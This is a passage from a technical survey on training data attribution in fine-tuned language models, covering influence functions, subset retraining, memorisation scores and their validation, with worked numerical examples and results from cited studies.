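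A different line of work changes the query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on a particular answer with the activity of a direction inside the network that represents a concept, such as sycophancy:

influence on concept v = ∇(activity of v on the query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A concept query can help explain why a model has acquired a general habit, which no single answer captures. Scoring 1,000 training examples this way took 1,170 seconds, about the same as with an ordinary influence function. A rougher version, which only measures how strongly each training example activates the concept, took 57 seconds. For a suspected stored answer, the ordinary query is better because the exact answer matters. A concept query could suit a suspected spurious feature, such as the general association between knights and honesty that may explain the failures on role-swapped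 puzzles.

### A default for a few thousand examples

For a dataset of this size, the gradients are feasible to compute, and the harder part is getting scores that reflect memorisation. A reasonable default is to start by fine-tuning a LoRA adapter with a fixed random seed and saving a checkpoint after every epoch. Bergson's training program is worth using from the start because it makes it possible to run MAGIC later.

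The developer can rank the training examples by self-influence using K-FAC on all the adapter's weights, with the same loss as in training and without scaling the gradients to length one. Averaging the scores over the checkpoints keeps examples that the model memorised early from dropping out of the ranking. Each checkpoint takes roughly two passes over the data, one to estimate the curvature and one to compute the gradients. For a five-epoch run with one checkpoint per epoch, this is about ten passes, or about twice the compute of the fine-tuning itself. Repeating the calculation with damping ten times higher and ten times lower shows how much the ranking depends on the damping.

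To measure reliance, the developer can use SOURCE with the same checkpoints to score a few hundred queries, using the contrast between right and wrong answers wherever the wrong answer is known. MAGIC is then worth the compute for the ten or twenty answers that matter most. The developer should group near-duplicates before scoring, and retrain without the whole group when one of its members ranks near the top.

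## Checking whether the influence scores are right

An influence calculation produces a ranking even when its assumptions fail. A developer therefore needs independent evidence that the model memorised the examples with the highest self-influence, and that the examples ranked highest for a query affect the answer. Retraining gives the most direct evidence, and it is practical with a few thousand fine-tuning examples if the developer uses each retrained model to help score every example.

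### Retraining on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang estimated memorisation scores as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each example, take the accuracy of the models that trained with it and subtract the accuracy of the models that trained without it.

Suppose a developer trains 100 models, each on a random half of the puzzles, so that about 50 of them train on any given puzzle. If 45 of those 50 solve it, and 15 of the other 50 do, the accuracies are 0.9 and 0.3 and the memorisation score is 0.6. Its standard error is

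√(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.3 × 0.7/50) = √0.006 ≈ 0.08

so the true value probably lies between 0.45 and 0.75. The same 100 models give a score for every other puzzle. They also give the influence of every puzzle on any new input, because the developer can run the saved models on that input and split them in the same way. Leaving out one puzzle at a time would take about 150,000 runs to reach the same precision for 3,000 puzzles.

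*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for data attribution, reports that fine-tuning an adapter for an eight-billion-weight model on about 10,000 examples for five epochs took roughly 24 hours of A6000 GPU time. At that rate, a run on 1,500 examples would take 3.6 hours, and 100 runs would take 360 hours.

A hundred runs are enough to measure a large score but leave many false positives among small ones. If the model solves a puzzle half the time whether or not it trained on it, the true score is 0 and the standard error is 0.1. Among 3,000 such puzzles, about 70 would score above 0.2 by chance, and about four would score above 0.3. Feldman and Zhang used 2,000 runs for ImageNet and 4,000 for smaller image datasets. A developer with less compute can train a fresh batch of models and check whether the top-scoring examples score highly again.

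The size of the subsets also affects the estimates. Feldman and Zhang trained on 70% of the data, which keeps each model closer to one trained on the full set but leaves fewer models that haven't seen a given example. In the calculation above, that would raise the standard error to 0.09. With half-size subsets, each model has only half as many other puzzles to learn from, so scores will often be higher than for the full dataset. These subsets also leave out many near-duplicates by chance, so a puzzle with one near-duplicate can still get a sizeable score.

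As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained a network once on the whole dataset, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This failed completely to detect memorised examples. The fixed layers had already trained on every example, so the examples left out of a subset still affected the model. For the same reason, every run in this check should start from the base model, not the fine-tuned one.

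### Rank agreement with retraining

The retrained models can also be used to test the influence scores for a single query. *FrED* (2026) describes the usual measure, the linear datamodelling score (LDS). For each subset, the developer adds up the influence scores of its examples to predict how well a model trained on that subset will do on the query. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the measured results. A value of 1 means the scores rank the subsets correctly, and 0 means they give no information about the ranking. If there were four subsets and the scores swapped the top two, the LDS would be 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses 100 random subsets, each containing half the data. This is the design described above, so the same models can serve both purposes.

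Most methods get low scores on language models. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and averaged the LDS over 50 queries. MAGIC reached 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that its own method reached 0.11 on a much smaller model, with 14 million weights, after a wide search over settings. A developer who uses K-FAC should expect weak agreement with retraining on random subsets.

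A low LDS doesn't settle whether the scores can detect memorisation. The LDS is calculated from sums of more than a thousand scores, most of them tiny, and errors in those may hide a correct estimate for the one or two examples that matter. A higher LDS wouldn't settle it either. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) tested TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, on fine-tuned GPT-2 and got an LDS of 0.16. Scores computed from GPT-2 before fine-tuning did slightly better. That model cannot have memorised the fine-tuning examples, so an LDS at this level must reflect something other than memorisation, probably similarities between the texts.

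The LDS also tests only predictions made by adding scores together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the model succeeds only if it trains on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. The groups play equal roles, so each should get a score of 1/4. Adding the scores then predicts the same result, 1/2, for a model trained on groups 1 and 2, which fails, and a model trained on groups 1 and 3, which succeeds.

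A more direct test here is the rank correlation, across all the examples, between self-influence and the memorisation scores from subset retraining. Counting how many of the top 100 examples by self-influence have high memorisation scores is also useful, because the warning depends on the top of the ranking.

### Variation between training runs

Retraining a model once without an example gives little evidence of that example's influence. Even two fine-tuning runs on the same data can store different examples, because the order of the examples and the starting adapter weights differ. For instance, models solve the puzzle discussed earlier 90% of the time after training on it and 30% of the time otherwise. If a developer trains one model with the puzzle and one without, there is a 63% chance that only the first model solves it. There is a 34% chance that both models get the same result, which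 would suggest that the puzzle has no effect, and a 3% chance that only the second solves it, which would suggest that training on the puzzle makes models worse at it.

This noise limits how well any influence method can appear to perform. To find the limit, the developer can split the 100 models into two sets of 50, compute memorisation scores from each set and correlate them. If the correlation is 0.6, even the true scores would correlate with the scores from either set at only about √0.6, or 0.77.

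Self-influence also varies between training runs, because it describes one trained model. Quirke and colleagues suggest averaging attribution results over several runs to make them more accurate. The average shows which examples the training procedure tends to memorise, but a puzzle with a memorisation score of 0.6 may or may not be stored in the model a developer deploys.

Because of this sensitivity to chance, some researchers instead arrange the training data so that only certain examples could have taught the model something, then check whether the attribution method finds those examples.

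### Known sources and word matching

Any test of this kind needs a word-matching baseline. The standard one is BM25, a search-engine formula that scores a training example by the words it shares with the query. It gives more weight to rare words, corrects for the example's length, and uses no information about the model.

The Oliver and Jacob puzzle shows why the baseline matters. An altered version shares almost every word with the original, so BM25 would rank the original first whether or not the model had stored it. If an influence method also ranks the original first, that result reveals nothing about the model. A better test uses many altered puzzles, each with an obvious original in the training data, and checks whether influence scores are higher for the originals that retraining shows to matter. BM25 would score all those originals about the same.

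Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test of influence functions in pretraining. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since this showed that the removed sentences had made the difference. They then counted how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set. The models were GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

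The results depended heavily on the pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars" (as opposed to the ungrammatical "There are all cars"), up to 86% of the top ten came from the removed set. The figure was at most 51% for questions such as "Which girls ran?" and for words like "anymore", which need a negative context, and at most 30% for reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself"). For facts, it was at most 35% in a general corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent method. It did best on all four grammatical patterns and came close to TrackStar, the best method for facts. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

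BM25 found the reflexive pronouns perfectly, probably because the right and wrong sentences differ only in a word such as "himself". It matched the best influence method on the questions and did worse on everything else.

Many of the "wrong" sentences were still relevant. For a query like "The boy hurt himself", "The boy hurt his knee" lacks the reflexive pattern but still links "boy" with a masculine pronoun. For facts, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Some of the rest contained just the wording of the relation, such as "capital of". A sentence about Paris alone may well have made the model more likely to answer "Paris", but the test would still count it as a mistake. Retraining without those sentences would show how many of them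 really were mistakes.

The factual results are also less certain. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, and only 52 facts in the general corpus and 261 in Wikipedia passed the filter. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed throughout.

They found that ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough for reflexive pronouns and negative-context words, where the contrast between right and wrong answers described earlier was essential. For the other patterns and for facts, rankings with and without the contrast were fairly similar. A developer who knows both the right answer to an altered puzzle and the stored one has good reason to use the contrast.

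### Results on fine-tuned models

Influence functions did much worse in an earlier test on fine-tuned models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They tested DataInf, LiSSA and plain gradient products against representation similarity, which compares a model's internal vectors for two texts.

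In one test, harmful examples made up 8% of the fine-tuning data, and each method had to find the training example most responsible for a harmful answer. The three gradient methods picked a harmful example in at most 7% of cases for Llama and 21% for Mistral. Representation similarity did so in at least 96%. In another test, a method was correct if it picked any training example of the same type as the query. On ten types of sentence transformation, the gradient methods scored between 14% and 39% for Llama, while representation similarity scored 100%. On ten types of arithmetic problem, every method scored at least 94%.

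One of the three explanations Li and colleagues give is that damping outweighs the curvature. If λ is large, (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, and the influence function reduces to a plain gradient product. They estimate the error of this approximation as about ‖H‖/λ², which is small compared with 1/λ only when λ is well above the largest curvature. Because the problem depends on the damping, repeating the calculation with less damping would reveal it.

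Another explanation is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence, and the accuracy of the gradient methods was unstable from one checkpoint to the next. The last explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in weights do not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and fine-tuning on harmful data both moved the weights by a distance of 0.13, but the success rate of harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and by about 91 with the harmful data. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an influence score multiplies the shift in the weights by the query's gradient, and so depends on the direction of the shift as well as its length.

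The tests also assume that the most influential examples belong to the same category as the query. Li and colleagues did not check this by leaving examples out of training. They fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected, and representation similarity gave better results on two of the three datasets. This shows that representation similarity can select useful training data, but not that it finds the examples a particular answer depends on. It also cannot rank examples by memorisation, because every example is perfectly similar to itself.

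Later work suggests that the choice of loss causes part of the failure. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. They worded the test queries differently from all the training documents. When one document taught each fact, TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC 70%. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, TRAK fell below 10% and EK-FAC fell to 45%. BM25 did well throughout because the function names were distinctive. Representation similarity did badly throughout, so its success in the earlier tests may depend on the target examples sharing a style or type of task.

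Yu and colleagues traced the problem to individual tokens. The gradient of the usual loss includes the factor of 1 − p described earlier, where p is the probability of the correct token. Once the model has learned a fact, the very token that states it therefore contributes almost nothing to the document's score. They replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], which removes the factor:

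gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

They also averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, so that irrelevant tokens could not dilute the score. In one setting, plain gradient products recovered 1% of the right documents. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, changing only the loss raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

Retraining supported the change. On a separate benchmark of real facts, the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained with eight seeds. Removing the right documents should reduce accuracy on the facts. The change increased this drop from 30% to 46% with EK-FAC and from 8% to 40% with TRAK. Nearly all the improvement on this benchmark came from the new loss.

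The same factor makes self-influence shrink after many epochs, so using the log-odds gradient would cancel the 625-fold fall calculated earlier. Yu and colleagues tested the tracing of facts, not self-influence, so it is uncertain whether this gradient improves a memorisation ranking. The developer can compute self-influence both ways and keep the version that agrees better with the subset-retraining scores.

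Jiao and colleagues compared attribution methods on practical tasks and found that no method was best on every task. These are some of their results for Llama models with eight billion weights. LESS is a gradient method designed for choosing fine-tuning data.

| Method | Choosing training data (accuracy on the MMLU exam, %) | Finding unsafe examples | Finding them among safe look-alikes | Tracing facts |
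|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60.2 | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 59.5 | – | – | 0.31 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The two columns on unsafe examples give the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The last column gives the share of supporting examples each method ranked in its top 50. EK-FAC is absent because Jiao and colleagues could not run it on a model of this size.

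The look-alikes were training examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. Adding them hurt every attribution method, which suggests that the rankings respond strongly to topic and style. In the fact-tracing task, Jiao and colleagues weakened the link between shared words and the right source by replacing some answers in the training data with a consistent wrong one, such as Google in place of Microsoft. They then traced the wrong answers the model learned back to the training data. BM25 had often scored best on earlier benchmarks of this kind, but here it did worse than the other three methods in the table.

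Jiao and colleagues also found that the wording of the query's answer can matter as much as the method. For a model with one billion weights, gradient similarity scored a perfect 1.00 at finding the unsafe examples from one dataset when each query used a reference answer, but 0.003 when the query used the model's own unsafe reply. They attribute the drop to noise in the gradients of generated text. For a puzzle, this is a reason to use the short final answer as the query instead of the model's full written solution.

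### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that poor agreement with retraining does not mean the estimates are wrong. They divide the gap between the two into five parts:

- Retraining starts from scratch, while an influence function starts from the trained weights.
- Damping keeps the weights close to where they were.
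- Training stopped before reaching a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The influence function is a first-order estimate.
- The software only approximates the inverse curvature.

In their experiments, which covered image classifiers and small language models among others, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap. None of these is a calculation error. They arise because the influence function estimates the answer to another question, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It consists of the weights θ that minimise

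(1/n) Σ D(outputs with θ, outputs with θˢ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ denotes the current weights. The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training data (measured by D), the second rewards a higher loss on example z, and the third penalises movement of the weights. In effect, the PBRF describes how the model would change if it unlearned z while leaving everything else as it was.

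To compare the two questions, Bae and colleagues removed training examples from classifiers of handwritten digits and measured the change in test loss. These are the Spearman correlations with the influence estimates:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
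| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Chance probably explains part of the near-zero correlations in the first column. For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen examples and retrained once for each example, and a typical digit has very little effect on a classifier. Memorised examples have larger effects, which should be easier to detect. Fine-tuning may reduce the first part of the gap, because every run begins from the same pretrained weights. It is less likely to reduce the third part, which was the largest for Bae and colleagues' small language models.

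Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF as the target of their influence estimates for large language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) still uses it as the reference for checking accuracy. Influence estimates reported as accurate may therefore match the PBRF without matching the results of retraining.

The PBRF is still informative for detecting memorisation. If the model solves a puzzle with a method that it also uses on hundreds of others, unlearning that puzzle would change its outputs on the others. The first term penalises those changes, so the response is small. If the model stored the answer separately, the loss on that puzzle can rise while the other outputs stay the same, so the response is large. Self-influence can therefore indicate how separate an answer is from the rest of what the model learned. But it does not measure how well the model would have done on the puzzle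 without training on it, which is the second term in the memorisation score. Self-influence is a reasonable way to choose which examples to investigate, but confirming that the model memorised them requires retraining.

### Reworded queries and manipulated data

The proposed warning connects reliance on training examples with failure on altered inputs, so it matters whether attribution works equally well on both versions of an input. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested how well several methods could trace an answer to its source when the question changed form. They continued the training of nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles and reworded versions of them. They then asked the models short questions about the articles, either plainly or in one of four disguised forms. The table shows how often a correct source appeared among the ten highest-ranked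 documents, averaged over the nine models:

| Form of the question | Best text-search method (%) | Text search plus model activations (%) | Trained ranking model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Content words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

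None of these methods is an influence function, and the researchers caution that a high rank does not prove that a document caused an answer. The figures still point to a risk in any comparison of original and altered inputs. If attribution becomes less accurate when the wording changes, the model's answer to a reworded puzzle may seem to rely less on the original puzzle even though it is the same stored answer. A developer could then mistake a failure of attribution for evidence that the model has learned a general method. Measuring reliance with the unaltered input avoids this problem. It also suits the developer, who wants the warning before users supply their own variants.

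*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) shows that outsiders who contribute training data can manipulate memorisation scores by changing the examples they provide. The setting is a data market where buyers pay more for examples with high scores. Do et al. demonstrated the attack mainly on image classifiers, where it also affected several substitutes for the memorisation score that take less compute. The contributor did not need to know which scoring method the buyer used. The model does memorise the altered examples, so the scores are correct in a narrow sense. But these examples could fill the top of a ranking and draw attention away from the memorised examples that affect real answers. The risk is small for a developer who wrote or generated the whole fine-tuning dataset, and greater for one who bought it or collected it from users.

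## Measuring how much is memorised and how much depends on it

Retraining on random subsets gives every fine-tuning example a memorisation score, and a developer then has to summarise thousands of scores. The share of examples above a threshold measures the scale of memorisation. Retraining without those examples measures how much of the model's accuracy depends on them. The proposed warning also requires a measure of how much a particular answer depends on a few stored examples, which neither figure provides.

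### The share of examples the model memorised

The average memorisation score adds little to what a developer already knows, because it is the overfitting gap described earlier. An average of 0.1 over 3,000 puzzles could mean that 300 puzzles score 1 and the rest 0, or that every puzzle scores 0.1. The model has clearly stored particular puzzles only in the first case.

The distribution of scores is more informative. In the three text datasets Zhang and colleagues studied, the number of documents fell roughly exponentially towards the highest scores, and the distributions had similar shapes. Sources within a dataset differed more than the datasets did. Articles from reuters.com had low scores on average, while documents from the United Nations Digital Library had high ones, possibly because many of them are multilingual.

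With a distribution of this shape, the choice of threshold largely determines the answer. Suppose the scores of 3,000 puzzles follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1:

| Threshold | Puzzles above it | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 406 | 13.5% |
| 0.3 | 149 | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.7% |

There is no standard threshold. Feldman and Zhang used 0.25 for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, and found that 18,099 of its 50,000 training images scored higher. They described 0.25 only as a significant level of memorisation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* requires the difference to be "large" and gives no number.

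Feldman and Zhang had a better reason for their other threshold, which required a training image to have an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image. They selected pairs twice, using separate sets of 2,000 models, and got 1,095 and 1,062 pairs. About 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other. A developer can choose a memorisation threshold in the same way, by splitting the retrained models into two batches and finding the lowest threshold at which both batches give mostly the same list of memorised examples.

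Reporting the share at several thresholds also helps, because a single typical value can hide the examples that matter. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) compared counterfactual memorisation across languages and found that French had a low median and that the differences between languages appeared among the high scores.

Self-influence alone cannot measure how much a model has memorised. Its size depends on the damping, the loss and the number of training epochs, so a value of 5 has no fixed meaning. Researchers therefore usually take the top 10% or 30% of the ranking, which fixes the share of examples in advance. To estimate how much is memorised from self-influence, a developer also needs memorisation scores from retraining for some examples, so that they can match self-influence values to scores such as 0.3.

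### Removing the most memorised examples

To measure impact, a developer removes the most memorised examples, retrains from the base model several times, and records the fall in test accuracy. Removing any examples leaves less to learn from, so the developer also needs to repeat this with random sets of the same size. The difference between the two falls is the effect of removing memorised examples in particular.

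Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3, and accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, probably because some were the only training examples of a rare kind.

A small change in overall accuracy can hide a large change for a few inputs. Feldman and Zhang also retrained on CIFAR-100 without the memorised images that had a strong influence on at least one test image. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images they had strongly influenced, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall fall. Impact tests should therefore include a separate accuracy figure for the inputs linked to the removed examples.

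Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, applied the removal test to fine-tuned language models. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained model with six layers, and froze everything except the last two layers and the output layer to save computation. They fine-tuned it on three classification tasks:

- SST-2: 6,920 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative.
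- SNLI: 10,000 pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second.
- Yahoo! Answers: 10,000 questions with answers, sorted into ten topics.

To rank the examples, they used a form of self-influence based on the probability p of the correct label:

score(z) = −∇pᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Since the loss is −log p, the gradient of p is −p∇L, and the score equals p × ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). This is p times the self-influence defined earlier, without the constant 1/n. An example the model failed to learn has a low p and therefore gets a lower score, as it would under the leave-one-out definition.

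The rankings on SST-2 were very stable across three training runs with different random seeds, with rank correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. Freezing most of the network probably helped, so rankings may be less stable for a model with many more trainable weights.

The top of the ranking contained unusual examples. SST-2 labels individual phrases as well as whole sentences, so Zheng and Jiang could calculate the average percentage of positive phrases in each group:

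| SST-2 training sentences | Negative sentences (%) | Positive sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most memorised 10% | 35.8 | 74.0 |
| All | 23.2 | 86.4 |
| Least memorised 10% | 14.9 | 94.5 |

One highly memorised SNLI example required the model to treat "keyboard" and "piano" as the same instrument, and the two words appeared as a pair only twice in the training data.

Zheng and Jiang retrained five times after each removal. On all three tasks, removing the most memorised examples lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones. On SST-2, removing the most memorised 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The effect is real but small, since on a test set of 1,821 sentences these drops amount to about 26 and 13 fewer correct answers.

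They also divided each score among the words of the example. Their method compares the example z with a blank version z′, which has the same label and length but a placeholder in place of every token. It estimates how p would change if training moved a little weight from z to z′:

replacement score(z) = −∇pᵀ H⁻¹ (∇L(z) − ∇L(z′))

The method then moves from the blank version to the real one in 50 small steps and adds up how much each token contributes to the change in the gradient. The tokens' totals sum to the replacement score.

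To check these token scores, Zheng and Jiang blanked out the highest-scoring tokens in the most memorised 10% of examples and measured how much influence the blanked version still had on the original. The reduction rate is the fraction of influence lost, so a fall from 10 to 4 would give a rate of 0.6. Blanking the highest-scoring tokens reduced the influence much more than blanking random ones, until almost 90% of the tokens were gone.

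The highest-scoring words tended to be ones associated with the wrong label. In a negative review they included "tremendous promise", and in a question labelled "Health" they included "business". The model had apparently memorised these examples as exceptions to associations that held in other examples. For a memorised logic puzzle, a developer could use token scores to estimate whether the answer is tied to the characters' names or to one of the statements, and so decide what to alter. But Zheng and Jiang tested only classifiers that output a single label.

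Tests on larger models have had mixed results. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset. When they removed the 2,000 examples with the most influence on 50 validation questions, accuracy on those questions was 0.38, compared with 0.57 after random removal. On RACE, a multiple-choice dataset, removing 2,000 of 10,000 examples gave 0.74, compared with 0.82 after random removal. They chose the examples by influence on the same questions they tested, so these results show that the influence scores found data those questions depended on, but do not measure the effect on accuracy in general.

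Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found much weaker effects. They fine-tuned four models with one to seven billion weights, and used influence functions to find the training examples that most affected whether a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected 2.5% of examples, or doubling their weight, changed this behaviour weakly and inconsistently, sometimes in the wrong direction. The smaller removal may explain part of the difference, since Ruis and colleagues removed 6% to 25% of the DROP examples. Models may also learn a general habit, such as declining to answer, from many examples, so they can still learn it from those that remain.

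When Luo and colleagues kept the selected instructions but rewrote the responses, the model's behaviour changed strongly in the intended direction, and more than when they rewrote random examples. A developer could adapt this test by giving a memorised puzzle a new answer, retraining, and checking whether the model repeats the new answer on altered versions of the puzzle. If it does, that would show that training on the puzzle can determine the model's answers to those versions. It would be weaker evidence that the puzzle with its original answer did so, because rewriting an example trains the model on a new answer as well as removing the old one.

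### How many examples one answer depends on

To measure reliance, the developer starts with an influence score s for each training example's effect on one answer. One summary is the share of the total absolute influence that belongs to the k highest-scoring examples. Another, which avoids having to choose k, is an effective number of examples:

effective number = (Σ|s|)² / Σs²

If 50 examples have equal scores and the rest have none, the effective number is 50. Economists use the same formula to measure how many firms effectively share a market. For reliance it is only an illustrative summary, not an established standard. These are three cases:

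| Influence scores | Share of the top example | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0.8 and twenty at 0.01 | 80% | 1.6 |
| A hundred at 0.01 | 1% | 100 |
| One at 0.8 and 2,999 errors of size 0.001 | 21% | 22 |

In the last case, the answer depends on one example, and the remaining scores are small errors that should be zero. These errors still raise the effective number to 22, because thousands of tiny scores add up to more than the one that matters. A developer can reduce this problem by estimating the typical size of the errors and setting any score smaller than that to zero. Calculating the measure separately for positive and negative scores also helps, because they have opposite effects on the answer.

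Grosse and colleagues used a closely related measure, √Σs² / Σ|s|, for the tokens within a single training sequence. They treated sequences with a ratio above 2/3, equivalent to fewer than 2.25 effective tokens, as probably spurious. Extreme concentration can therefore indicate error as well as memorisation.

They also measured how concentrated influence was across whole pretraining sequences. For a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. They call this measure very crude and suspect that it understates the concentration, because many small positive scores may be noise that negative scores would cancel. But 1% of a scan of several million sequences is tens of thousands, compared with 30 examples in a fine-tuning set of 3,000.

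The highest scores followed a power law, in which a few values are far larger than the rest. For three queries, the fitted distribution had an infinite standard deviation. If a developer scores only a sample of the training data, the effective number can therefore depend heavily on whether the sample includes one of the rare, very influential examples. This is a good reason to score the whole fine-tuning set.

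Shares also don't show the size of the effect. A score of 1 means that the example raised the answer's log-probability by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. Suppose the top example for one answer scores 0.2 out of a total of 0.4, and the top example for another scores 1 out of 4. The first example has the larger share (50% against 25%). But if each answer has a probability of 0.9, removing its top example would lower the first answer's probability to about 0.74 and the second's to about 0.33. In the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1, which fits the earlier finding that no single sequence accounted for an answer.

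Ruis and colleagues calculated the influence of five million pretraining documents on the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the answer's information content, −log p. Individual documents usually had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones. But for the larger model, the top documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones.

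One explanation Ruis and colleagues offer is that a model must see a fact several times to memorise it, which spreads the influence over many documents. Noise is another possibility, since the top document for the mathematical question with the most concentrated influence was an unrelated table of lunar eclipses.

The factual and mathematical questions differed more clearly in what their influential documents contained. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents also tended to have similar influence on different questions that used the same mathematical method. For two questions about the slope of a line, the documents' influence scores had a correlation of 0.89, although some of this came from the similar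 layout of the answers.

That comparison between questions could correct a weakness in the effective number. Suppose five well-explained puzzles taught a model the general method, and those five dominate the scores for every new puzzle. The effective number is about five each time, even though the model is not repeating stored answers. If the model were repeating them, each answer would depend on a different training puzzle. A developer should check whether the top examples are specific to one answer or shared by many, and report the largest score alongside the effective number.

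Both studies examined only pretraining data, so a developer has no published figure to use as a warning threshold for a fine-tuned model.

### When the training set contains near-duplicates

Near-duplicates lower one another's memorisation scores, which can distort all of these measures. Suppose a fine-tuning set has five copies of a puzzle, and models solve it 95% of the time if they trained on at least one copy and 20% of the time otherwise. Removing one copy leaves accuracy at 95%, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Each copy's self-influence will also be close to zero. Removing all five copies lowers accuracy by 75 percentage points.

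Retraining on random halves of the data gives an expected score of 0.75/16, or about 0.05, because one subset in 16 excludes all four of the other copies. This score is too small to detect with 100 models.

*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the same failure with a simple classifier trained on clusters of points. Every point that shares a cluster with another has a leave-one-out value of zero, and only isolated points have a nonzero value. A ranking by leave-one-out effect can therefore put harmless outliers at the top and miss the answers the dataset repeats most often.

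Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the problem in a fine-tuned language model. Their dataset contained 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and another 100 records in five versions each. One version had the original answer, and the others each had one randomly replaced token. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion weights, 1,000 times on random halves of the data. They then measured self-influence exactly, as the change in loss between models that had trained on a record and models that had not:

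| Average result from Meeus and colleagues | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence (change in loss) | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the training answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Near-duplicates cut self-influence to about a third, even though the model reproduced those answers far more closely. Self-influence did not fall to zero, probably because with three epochs of training, each extra version could still lower the loss further. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model correctly reproduced the two other names a fish merchant had considered, but invented the merchant's name and gave the wrong decade.

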